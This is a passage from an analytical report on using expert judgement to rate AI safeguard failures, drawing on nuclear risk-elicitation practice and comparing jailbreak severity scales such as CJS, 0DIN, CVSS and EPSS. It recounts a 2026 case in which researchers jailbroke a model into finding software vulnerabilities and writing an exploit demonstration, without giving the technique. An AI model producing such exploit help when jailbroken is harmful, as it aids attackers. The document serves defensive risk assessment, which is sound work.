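Few studies have directly checked whether experts' performance on seed questions carries over to the real ones. In one of the Delft studies, five employees of a property investor estimated office rents in large Dutch cities as seed questions and the rents of the firm's own buildings as the real ones. A year later, the analysts looked up the actual rents. Over both sets of questions together, performance weighting was better calibrated than equal weighting, though the medians from equal weighting were slightly closer to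 the true values. The experts who gave the widest and narrowest ranges on the seed questions also did so overall. These results are encouraging, but the two kinds of question were very similar.

Questions with known answers worked less well for a panel on space debris. The organisers wanted to know how much debris would be in orbit over the next ten years, so they asked how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers went up and down with no clear pattern. Their scores therefore depended on knowledge they lacked and may not have needed for the real question. General-knowledge questions are no substitute for questions from the experts' own fields. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which scores on almanac questions did not predict how well experts did in those fields.

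Experts can also be well calibrated without having useful knowledge. After each day's close, nine experts on option trading estimated the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. They were very well calibrated, but a simple forecast based on historical averages was just as accurate.

The most relevant case for AI may be a Dutch study of flood defences. The experts had to judge how far predicted water levels would differ from real ones when the water stood more than 3.5 metres above the baseline. The organisers had measurements only for levels around 2 metres, so they based the seed questions on those. The same gap arises when experts are tested on ordinary cyberattacks and then asked to judge catastrophic ones. The seed questions can show who understands ordinary cases, but extreme cases may work differently.

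### Seed questions for AI safeguards

Hemming and colleagues recommend seed questions that draw on the same knowledge as the real question, have the same format, and are neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard. They prefer questions about the future to questions about the past. For AI, it is especially hard to write questions that are relevant, have secret answers, and stay usable for a reasonable time. The answer to a question tied to a specific date doesn't change, but the question stops being usable if the answer leaks or if models and safeguards change so much that it no longer tests useful knowledge.

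The table gives a provisional judgement of five possible sources.

| Source | Relevance to severity | Secrecy | How fast it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished red-team times | High for how easily a safeguard fails, low for damage | Good if the testers are not on the panel | Fast, with each new model or filter |
| Bug-bounty outcomes | Moderate | Uncertain, because outsiders know their own results | Fast, once the developer fixes the flaw |
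| Held-out benchmark scores | Low to moderate | Good until publication | Very fast |
| Results of uplift trials | High for uplift, low for the number of attackers | Good until publication | Moderate, but results arrive slowly |
| Closed investigations of past failures | High | Good outside the developer, poor inside it | Moderate |

A red team is a group of testers who attack a safeguard at the developer's request. How long they take to break it is a natural seed question, but some testers never succeed, which leaves no time to compare with the experts' answers. The organisers could instead ask what percentage of testers got past the filter within eight hours. This would test what experts know about getting around safeguards, which matters for judging how much a nine-day gap added, but not what they know about what a successful attacker would do next.

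Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Asking experts to estimate the percentage of jailbreak reports that outside testers can reproduce would be better than asking them to estimate next quarter's median payment for those reports. Payments depend on the developer's budget and on its own view of how serious each flaw is, so an expert who predicts them well may only be good at predicting the developer's opinion, which an independent panel is supposed to check.

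Benchmark scores are precise and plentiful, and a developer can withhold them until the panel has answered. But they measure what a model can do, which is only indirectly related to the harm a safeguard failure causes. They are also likely to rise together, so ten scores for one new model provide little more evidence of the panel's accuracy than one. Ransomware losses in several regions have the same problem. A few scores from different models and years would be more useful than many from the same release.

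An uplift trial gives some participants access to a model and compares their results with those of a group without it. Experts have already forecast the results of one such trial, which tested laboratory skills. Trials measure a model's effect more directly than any other source, but they are slow and each produces only a few figures. Their participants may also be quite unlike real attackers, and the model may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

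Questions about closed investigations are the most similar to the real task. Before the panel rates the nine-day gap, it could estimate what percentage of flagged accounts two investigators had classed as malicious after an earlier failure. But the developer usually holds the answers and decides which cases to offer. It could choose cases that turned out to be harmless, which would favour experts who expect little harm, and its own employees might already know the results. An outside organisation should therefore see the full list of cases, draw the questions at random and keep the answers sealed. The developer's experts could still advise the panel, but should not receive a weight based on cases they may have heard about.

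Many natural questions about AI incidents, such as how many accounts went on to commit a theft, have the answer zero. Hemming and colleagues advise against such questions in the classical model, because the scoring requires an expert's 5th percentile and median to differ, and both may be zero. Experts who answer remotely may also find the sources of the answers while preparing their estimates, as happened in one exercise.

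A workable set might contain 15 to 20 questions, mostly from closed investigations and red-team tests, with a few trial results where they exist. The organisers would have to replace many questions whenever the developer introduced a new model or safeguard. They would also need to score the experts before any failure occurred, because the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline.

Even this set would barely test how well experts estimate the size of the damage. The closest seed questions would probably be about forthcoming figures on losses from ordinary cyberattacks, which have the same limitation as the 2-metre water levels. One reasonable response is to weight experts by performance only for quantities similar to the seed questions, such as the chance of getting past a filter, and equally for the damage. If the organisers can find no relevant seed questions, Cooke and Goossens advise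 a more modest aim, such as a survey of expert opinion. The developer should then present the result as a survey.

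## Expert judgement in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear analysts also need figures for events too rare to count. They usually ask experts to estimate a missing input to the plant's risk model, and seldom ask them for the final answer.

### A risk study of five plants

The first big study of US reactor risk appeared in 1975, when reactors had less than 200 years of combined service. According to a later account by the NRC, the analysts relied mainly on oil and gas pipeline records, adjusted for pipe length, to estimate how often reactor pipes would break.

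Its successor, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150 after its report number, covers five plants. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) lists what the experts assessed: how often and in what ways equipment would fail, whether operators could recover, how an accident would unfold, and how radioactive material would behave. Each question was part of a larger calculation. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes the formal process for eliciting and documenting these judgements as one of the study's major contributions.

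The Commission ordered a peer review because the study would influence the NRC's policy on severe accidents. The NRC set up a committee under Herbert Kouts to examine the second draft of June 1989, and the American Nuclear Society formed another. Both final reports went to the Commissioners in August 1990, and the study came out that December. Reviewers can check the reasoning behind such estimates, but severe accidents are too rare to show whether the estimates are accurate.

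### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power companies' research body, separately estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. The US Geological Survey had advised the NRC that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard.

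The teams had consulted some of the same experts and ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's average hazard figures were consistently higher, often by a wide margin. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1992) pointed to differences in how the teams had elicited expert opinion. It also noted that Livermore had used more ground motion models, which predict how hard the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake, and that its models covered a wider range of opinion.

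Part of the gap came from the fifth of Livermore's five ground-motion experts. Analysts commonly reported Livermore's results both with and without that expert. As in the filter example, one extreme estimate pulls an ordinary average much further than a median, and the Department of Energy found the medians more stable. Leaving out the fifth expert, like leaving out expert B, is only justified if somebody has looked at the reasons for the estimate.

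### The SSHAC process

Disagreements of this kind had left engineers and regulators arguing over how much shaking a plant should be able to withstand. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI therefore sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). In its 1997 report, *Recommendations for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, the committee concluded that competent specialists had done both studies, and that some of the most serious discrepancies came from how they had obtained their inputs.

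Its remedy was to give SSHAC panels a different goal, which is to represent "the center, body, and range" of the informed technical community's views. These terms mean roughly the middle of expert opinion, the region where most of it lies, and how far the defensible views extend.

The SSHAC process separates roles that most panels combine. Resource experts present data without judging the question. Proponent experts argue for an answer and defend it against challenges. Integrators then build a distribution meant to represent the views of the wider technical community. They decide how much support each model would have among informed specialists, so an expert with an extreme model doesn't automatically get a fifth of the weight on a panel of five.

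The NRC describes four levels of study, which become more complex and expensive from 1 to 4.

| Level | Who does the work | Workshops | Peer review in the original scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team of integrators | None required, limited interaction | Late |
| 2 | A small team of integrators, with resource and proponent experts | Up to two face to face | Late |
| 3 | A larger team of integrators with a leader, the same kinds of expert, and a data team | At least three | Throughout |
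| 4 | A panel of evaluators, with a separate team that facilitates and integrates | At least three, for all participants | Throughout |

Since a 2018 update, reviewers have taken part throughout at every level.

The weakness of this approach is that the community may be wrong. A panel could represent its field perfectly and still reproduce the field's overconfidence, and the process has no seed questions to reveal it. This is a real possibility, since roughly three-quarters of the experts in the newer scored panels fell below the usual calibration cutoff. The informed community is also harder to identify for AI safeguards. Many of the people who know a filter best work for its developer, and a panel without them might lack the knowledge it needs.

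### Pipe breaks and the averaging rule

The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), or NUREG-1829, reports a panel's estimates of how often a reactor's pipes and other passive parts would break and let cooling water escape. NRC rules require emergency cooling that can cope with a complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor coolant system. The agency needed the estimates to decide whether large breaks were rare enough to base the standard on a smaller one.

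Panel members estimated the factors that contribute to a break and how uncertain they were about each. The analysts used these answers to calculate each member's frequencies for six sizes of break and three periods in a plant's life before combining the results across members. The experts largely agreed about what makes pipes break, but their numerical estimates varied much more.

The analysts then tested how much the group's answer depended on their own choices, including the shape of the distributions, a correction for overconfidence and the rule for averaging. The averaging rule mattered most. Averaging on a log scale gave results that were close to the panel's median and generally consistent with both operating experience and earlier estimates. Ordinary averaging and averaging the members' whole distributions both gave significantly higher mean frequencies and 95th percentiles.

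The NRC did not recommend a single set of frequencies for every use, and its staff considered the full range of results when they chose a break size for the proposed rule.

The operating record gave the analysts some reason to trust the lower figures, although it provides little evidence about the largest breaks. A developer choosing between averages of the five estimates for the filter failure would have no comparable record.

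### The Idaho guideline, step by step

A pipe-break study on this scale would be far too slow for an inspector's finding. The closest nuclear precedent for a severity panel is a much smaller procedure from Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC's analysts had been consulting experts informally, and *Simplified Expert Elicitation Guideline For Risk Assessment Of Operating Events* (Boring, Gertman and colleagues, 2005) gave them a documented method instead. The method serves both the colour ratings and the related programme that studies past events.

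1. **Check that experts are necessary.** The analyst first looks for an answer in event reports, research, manufacturers' data, operating records and tests. Experts come in only if these are inadequate and the event is new, rare, complex or poorly understood. The added core damage frequency must also exceed 1 in a million a year, the top of the green band.
2. **Write down the problem.** Before contacting anyone, the analyst fills in a worksheet with a summary of the fault, the initial risk results, the assumptions and the exact quantity required. Every expert receives the same sheet and documents.
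3. **Find the experts.** The guideline recommends three and accepts two. A colour rating can rest on a single expert if time is short, although Boring and colleagues warn that one person's estimate may be inaccurate and impossible to replicate.
4. **Interview them separately.** Each expert restates the problem, explains which factors matter, and only then gives a median failure probability and a 95th percentile. The expert checks the completed worksheet afterwards.
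5. **Compare the answers.** If they agree within a factor of three, no meeting is usually necessary. Otherwise the analyst holds a one-hour discussion, preferably within a week, and records any dissent.
6. **Put the result into the plant model.** The analyst uses the consensus figures or, if there is no consensus, the ordinary average of the medians and of the 95th percentiles. A curve fitted to these two numbers goes into the risk calculation.

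In 2005, analysts had 90 days to assign a colour rating, and the whole procedure had to fit within that time. For the largest risks, with an added frequency of around 1 in 10,000 a year, Boring and colleagues refer analysts who need three or more experts to a fuller NRC manual.

The guideline's procedure reduces some biases but could introduce others. Drawing experts from different kinds of employer makes a shared blind spot less likely, and asking for reasons before numbers discourages hasty answers. But the first worksheet may include default failure rates as a baseline, which could anchor the experts' estimates. In the meeting, the analyst presents the average estimate before discussion and then steers the group towards consensus. A facilitator following the IDEA protocol would avoid both the early baseline and the push for agreement.

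The experts get no training in probability, because Boring and colleagues thought it would take a lot of time and might bring little benefit. But the form for recording the median labels it "Percent of Time There's a 50/50 Likelihood of Hardware Failure", which is a different quantity, so an expert who relied on the label could easily answer the wrong question.

### Two engineers and a pump

Boring and colleagues give an example based on a real incident. Air had collected in a pipe leading to a plant's high-pressure injection pumps, which force cooling water into the reactor after a leak. The pumps had not been needed while the air was there. The analyst asked two engineers for the probability that the pumps would have failed if an accident had required them to draw water through that pipe.

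| | Interview | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 25 minutes | 10% | 20% |
| Second engineer | 40 minutes | 25% | 90% |

The medians differed by a factor of 2.5, so the analyst did not hold a meeting. The upper figures differed by a factor of 4.5, and the engineers' reasons differed even more. The first engineer thought mainly about the pump, noting that the air bubbles seemed well dispersed and that the pump would already be running when they arrived. The second thought the outcome depended almost entirely on the size of the leak. Air would stop the pump if the leak was small but not if it was large, with the dividing line probably at a break 2 to 6 inches across.

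A conversation would have been worthwhile here. If the second engineer was right, the analyst could have split the problem into small and large leaks and used a separate failure probability for each in the plant model. Under the factor-of-three rule, similar numbers count as agreement even when the experts have different theories. The example's appendix does suggest that an analyst with time to spare might hold a meeting about the upper figures.

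The example also contains arithmetic errors. The worksheet records averages of 15% and 57.5%, but they should be 17.5% and 55%. The spreadsheet that fits the curve then uses the formula for a curve's peak as if it gave the median. The fitted curve has a median of about 24% and a mean of 26%, whereas a correct fit to the correct averages would have a mean of about 22%. The worksheets are complete enough for an outsider to find these mistakes, which is a good argument for publishing them.

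### What the plant model adds

The mistakes would probably not have changed the colour of the finding. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident requires the pumps to work in this way once in 1,000 years, and that all the other ways of cooling the reactor then fail one time in 50. If the fault lasts all year and the pumps would otherwise be very reliable, the added core damage frequency is:

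1/1,000 × 1/50 × probability that the pumps fail

| Probability that the pumps fail | Added core damage frequency, per year | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (first engineer) | 2 in a million | White |
| 25% (second engineer) | 5 in a million | White |
| 100% (certain failure) | 20 in a million | Yellow |

Even if both engineers had badly underestimated the danger, the finding could have moved up by only one band, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and the rest of the calculation limits the effect of a wrong estimate. This doesn't show that the engineers were right, since nobody scored them. The frequencies in the rest of the model could also be wrong, though they are based on operating data.

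In the nine-day filter case, experts would have to supply almost every number, and the calculation would have no well-tested figures to limit their errors. Nuclear practice is therefore much better support for using expert judgement as an input to a risk model than for using it in place of one.

The guideline's procedure for human error depends even more on existing figures. Experts start from a base rate of 1 error in 100 diagnoses and multiply it by factors for eight conditions, such as stress, training and procedures. In a second example, two analysts assessed a plant's decision to operate a faulty valve by hand instead of repairing it. They reached similar error probabilities but disagreed about the causes. One multiplied the base rate by 20 for incomplete procedures and by 2 for poor work practices, which gives 40%. The other multiplied it by 5 for procedures, 10 for equipment design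 and 2 for work practices, and arrived at 50% after a standard correction.

Another industry can adopt such a procedure more easily than it can reuse the numbers. Paltrinieri and Øien (2014), in *Expert Judgment in Human Reliability Analysis*, set out to adapt the human-error form to offshore oil and gas. The first question they drafted for their experts was whether the nuclear base rates should be different in that industry. AI developers could copy the worksheets, but they would have no base rates to use with them.

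### The NRC's 2024 guidance

In 2011 the Commission asked its staff for guidance that would make the formal use of expert judgement consistent across the agency. In the NRC's *Discussion and Detailed Descriptions for Options 1 and 2*, the staff estimated that detailed guidance would take 39 staff-months and high-level guidance 26, and warned that the benefits of the detailed version might not justify the effort. After three pilot panels and a white paper in 2016, the NRC published the final guidance as NUREG-2255 in November 2024. It is not legally binding, and SSHAC's rules still apply to earthquake studies.

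Staff should consider an elicitation only if three conditions hold: a decision, or a model that supports one, depends on the answer; the available information is sparse or uncertain; and the likely improvement is worth the time and money. Saving money is not a sufficient reason. The NRC stresses that elicitation is no substitute for data, and that staff should collect data instead wherever they can. If a company's safety case for a critical system lacks evidence, reviewers should ask the company for more evidence rather than fill the gap with their own judgement.

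An elicitation that goes ahead should follow seven principles:

- The panel represents the technical community.
- Its members judge independently of their employers and of one another, and take responsibility for the result.
- They are as free of conflicts of interest as is practical, and disclose any that remain.
- They consider the full range of data and models.
- They discuss the evidence and take account of each other's views.
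- They follow a structured process.
- The organisers document the inputs, the process, the results and their limitations.

The staff then work through ten steps, from defining the problem to documenting the result, with independent reviewers involved throughout. The staff can scale each step to the importance of the question, but must explain any step they leave out. In the full version, the experts hold one workshop to examine the evidence, one to make individual judgements and one to review the combined result. There are usually four to six proponent experts, because the pilots became hard to manage with more than six or seven. A session should last no more than three days.

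Unlike the Idaho guideline, the 2024 guidance includes training on bias. Experts should receive this training before they see the data, so that early figures do not anchor them. Experts who will estimate very small probabilities also practise doing so. Guidance on how to weight experts is still listed as future work.

The pilots show that experts on a carefully run panel can still interpret terms and questions differently. In one pilot, on leaks through valves, the experts used "common cause failure", a standard term in their field, to mean several different things. The organisers discovered this only at the group workshop, after training and individual interviews. In another, on human error, the organisers asked how likely a given condition was to lead to a certain failure, but several experts instead estimated how often the condition occurred. One continued to do so despite repeated explanations,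 and the lead integrator had to exclude that expert's answers.

These panels also take a lot of people's time. A pilot on fire damage to electrical cables involved three resource experts, four proponents, four integrators and three peer reviewers. The NRC advises organisers to distribute the data at least a month before the first workshop, but in the human-error pilot the experts received it about two weeks before. In the valve pilot, important design information arrived only a week before the interviews.

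*Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a single online workshop of two and a half hours with four specialists from the NRC and two from industry. Two more took part by email. The organisers had no resources for peer reviewers, and they collected advice on how to estimate the time operators need for a task rather than numerical estimates. The workshop shows that a small team can follow most of the elicitation principles with few resources, but it does not show that such a team can produce a reliable probability in an afternoon.

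Some of the NRC's rules would suit AI severity ratings. Panels should record how long their judgement will remain valid and which changes would require a new one. For an AI safeguard, the release of a new model would be an obvious example. Employees of a company with a stake in the result should not act as judges unless their knowledge is unique. A developer's engineers could instead serve as resource experts, explaining how the safeguard works and answering questions while others estimate the harm.

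The preference for data would also change the order of work. For the nine-day gap, the developer would have investigators read the histories of the 600 accounts before asking a panel how many belonged to attackers. The panel could then focus on what the investigators could not find out, such as how much the gap improved an attacker's chances.

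## Severity scales for jailbreaks and software flaws

A single security engineer, rather than a panel, usually rates a software flaw. The engineer fills in a form, choosing a level for each of several features, such as how easily an attacker could use the flaw, and a fixed formula converts these choices into a severity band. The rating still relies on expert judgement, but nobody records how uncertain the engineer is or scores the engineer on questions with known answers. AI developers began drafting a similar form for jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, after a dispute over a single report led to two leading models being taken offline.

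### The Fable 5 shutdown

The AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable strong safeguards and offered it to everyone. It supplied Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about the findings on Thursday night. At least five other companies also contacted officials. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday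 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. A letter followed at about 5:30 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could export either model or give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Reuters obtained the letter, which expressed concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, as Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported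 the shutdown shortly after midnight.

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. On 30 June it ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

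### What the two sides disagreed about

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how bad the model's output was, though nobody seems to have disputed what the model had produced. Officials called it a national security threat, and a source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was fairly simple, that other models could do the same, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response was well out of line with the report, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI.

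Testing could settle part of this. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. These results are Anthropic's own, but another laboratory could easily repeat the tests.

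It was harder to judge how far the method reached. A reported jailbreak shows only some of what a technique can do, and a safeguard that fails on something minor might also fail on something serious. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos, so officials were probably worried that someone could reach Mythos-level abilities through Fable. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any such abilities. Officials could not yet know that on the Friday afternoon, so they could only have estimated a probability. If they had estimated a 3% chance that the method would extend to attacks causing $200 million of added damage, the expected damage would have been $6 million, even if every output in Amazon's report was harmless.

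The two sides had no agreed scale on which to state their views. Anthropic pointed out that governments had no standard for when to act on a jailbreak. While the controls were still in force, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion and recommended a set process for the US government to collect reports of jailbreaks, assess their severity and calibrate its response (CNAS, 2026).

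### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version for comment soon after Fable's return. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Raters score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the rater judges | Low score | High score |
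|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models an attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
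| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

The rater adds the four scores and uses the total to find the severity level. If capability gain is zero, the finding is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, raters may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, because no fix will be available soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other open findings.

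Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In the examples, somebody jailbreaks an imaginary model into finding it. The jailbreak is serious in December 2021, when the examples assume that no other tool can find the flaw. Essentially the same model behavior would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

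By this logic, Amazon's report would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, given what Anthropic found when it tested other models. That rating would have vindicated Anthropic's position in June. A rating should depend on what a failure adds, so this result doesn't make the scale wrong. But the result favors Anthropic, and a zero on capability gain ends the scoring before the rater considers breadth, so there is good reason for someone else to check how the scale handles a method whose full reach is unknown.

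### A baseline that moves

Because severity is measured against existing tools, a rating can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Severity can also rise if every other developer blocks a certain kind of help, since a jailbreak that still provides it would become more valuable to attackers. A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. The comparison should leave the other models' safeguards on, because a jailbreak does help an attacker if the alternatives refuse.

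A worse problem arises when many models fail in the same way. Suppose attackers can get the same dangerous help from five developers' models. Each developer can rate its own failure at zero because the other four models would still provide that help. Each would be right that fixing its model alone achieves nothing, but fixing all five would remove a real danger.

The bounty programme 0DIN takes almost the opposite approach in its own jailbreak score, which runs from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* adds up to 2.5 points for the share of vendors a jailbreak affects and up to 1.5 for the share of models. A technique that works across all vendors and models therefore gains points from 0DIN but may lose them on the CJS scale. The two approaches suit different decisions. A developer choosing what to fix needs to know what its own fix would achieve, while a regulator also needs to know what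 would happen if every developer fixed the problem.

### Adding up ranks

Scores such as 1, 2 and 3 rank findings without showing how far apart they are. Adding scores from different axes assumes that a point is worth the same on each axis.

The risk model by Murray and colleagues multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Adding points across the axes would make sense if every point on every axis multiplied expected harm by the same amount, because adding the points would then be equivalent to multiplying their effects on harm, just as adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying numbers. But the draft gives no evidence that the points have equal effects. Suppose all four axes ran from 0 to 4, each point of capability gain multiplied harm by 10, and each point on the other axes multiplied it by 2.

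| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total | Relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help, narrow and hard to find | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 80,000 |
| Slight help, broad, easy and public | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 41,000 |

The second jailbreak's total is nearly twice the first's, but it does about half the harm. Raters could use their discretion to raise the first jailbreak's rating but not to lower the second's, so a developer might prioritize the wrong one.

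This weakness is starker in 0DIN's formula. Danger of the outputs counts for 30% of the score, so a technique with no dangerous outputs and full marks for everything else would score 7 out of 10. CJS prevents that result by stopping the scoring when capability gain is zero, but a gain of one point is enough for scoring to continue.

### "Several times more serious"

Anthropic intends each CJS level to be "several times more serious than the last", but does not say how many times, or in what unit. A critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one if the factor is 3, and 1,000 times as serious if it is 10, the factor between the NRC's upper colours.

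The factor by which seriousness rises from each level to the next, starting at CJS-1, matters when a rater is unsure. Suppose an expert gives a jailbreak a 90% chance of being CJS-0, an 8% chance of CJS-2 and a 2% chance of CJS-4. With a factor of 3, its expected seriousness is about 0.8 times that of one low finding. With a factor of 5 it is 2.9 times, and with a factor of 10 it is 21 times, or about twice that of a medium finding. Whether the 2% chance of CJS-4 should drive the response therefore depends on this factor, which nobody has set.

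If a severity scale has no unit, later events also cannot show that a rating was wrong. The obvious unit for cyberattacks would be expected damage in dollars.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, ranks four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Another team could test these estimates by trying to jailbreak the models for less. The estimates measure how hard a safeguard is to break, but a cheap jailbreak may still do little damage.

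### Do raters agree?

Software security has much longer experience with rubrics. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a precedent, gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. It is meant to let different people rate the same flaw comparably, but their ratings often differ. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored some components inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to the same flaws. Most raters knew about such problems and still considered CVSS useful.

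Modest disagreement on the parts of a rubric can change the band. In an invented example, a scale has four axes and bands four points wide. On each axis, a rater has an 80% chance of choosing the right score and a 10% chance each of being one point too high or too low. Two such raters choose the same score on an axis 66% of the time. They put the finding in different bands 38% of the time if the correct total is at the edge of a band, but only 9% of the time if it is in the middle. Raters should therefore report the total as well as the band, so readers can see which findings are borderline.

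Anthropic's draft includes sample scores but no trial in which separate raters scored the same reports. Such a trial would need few resources. Ten raters, half of them employed by developers, could each score the same 20 past reports independently. If they disagreed mainly about capability gain, the rubric's wording on that factor would need revision. The problem would be the raters if developers' employees gave consistently different scores from the others.

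According to Ferreira (2026), in the November report *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a newer CVSS-style rating of its own. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of the four CJS axes. A scale shared by several developers would help only if they all meant the same thing by "high."

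### From severity scores to exploitation data

Even perfect agreement would not show that a score is useful. CVSS scores rate how severe a flaw could be in theory, without regard to whether attackers are using it or can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written by a security commentator, cites research published by the Association for Computing Machinery which found that choosing which flaws to fix first by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking at random. US government agencies nevertheless based their repair deadlines on these scores for years. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced that rule with a decision procedure called SSVC.

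Meanwhile, records of real attacks had made a statistical alternative possible. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features of the flaws and data from security companies that watch for attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, its third version performed 82% better than earlier ones, and organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work a CVSS-based strategy takes.

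Anyone deciding how much to trust EPSS ratings can check their calibration against later attacks, which is the main advantage of EPSS for this purpose. A CVSS score of 7.5 cannot be checked this way because it is not a prediction. EPSS covers only likelihood, not how important a system is to its owner, so somebody has to judge the consequences separately.

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) yet. Software flaws are numerous, and many companies can observe attacks on them, whereas most evidence that someone has used a jailbreak is in one developer's logs. Each jailbreak may also stop working within weeks. But a developer could start collecting the data now by asking its raters an EPSS-style question about every report: how many accounts will try this technique in the next 30 days? The developer can search its logs for the technique even after blocking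 it, so it could check the forecasts against a count, though an incomplete one. Within a year or so, the results would show which raters are calibrated, and the questions could also serve as seed questions for a panel.

A severity scale would still need to treat deployment separately. An article in Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. A developer could rate the technique once and let customers adjust the rating for their own deployments, but the article's author doubts that most organisations would, because most never adjusted their CVSS scores.

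### Who does the rating

Developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that this gives developers an incentive to understate severity. Developers like to advertise models that withstand outside testing, and a record of serious flaws could help plaintiffs in court. Many of their severity rubrics are secret and differ between companies, so a finding that one developer puts in its top class might receive a low rating from another.

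Their evidence is mostly personal experience. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, finds that developers listen but dispute how severe the flaws are and set their own timetable for repairs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper told SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. These accounts show neglect and disagreement, which are not quite the same as systematic under-rating. To measure under-rating, outside experts would have to re-rate a random sample of a developer's closed cases without seeing the original ratings.

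People who report jailbreaks have interests too. A bounty hunter may earn more for a serious finding, and a testing organisation gains attention from one. In the Fable case, Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a cloud provider with customers to protect, while Moussouris had the report from Anthropic. The argument over who should own the scale also involves interested parties. Resilient Cyber would prefer an owner outside the AI companies and suggests AIVSS, a project at the security organisation OWASP, but its author is a founding member of AIVSS, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The Frontier Model Forum is hardly more independent. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), describes it in *The AI Security Landscape* as an industry-supported non-profit.

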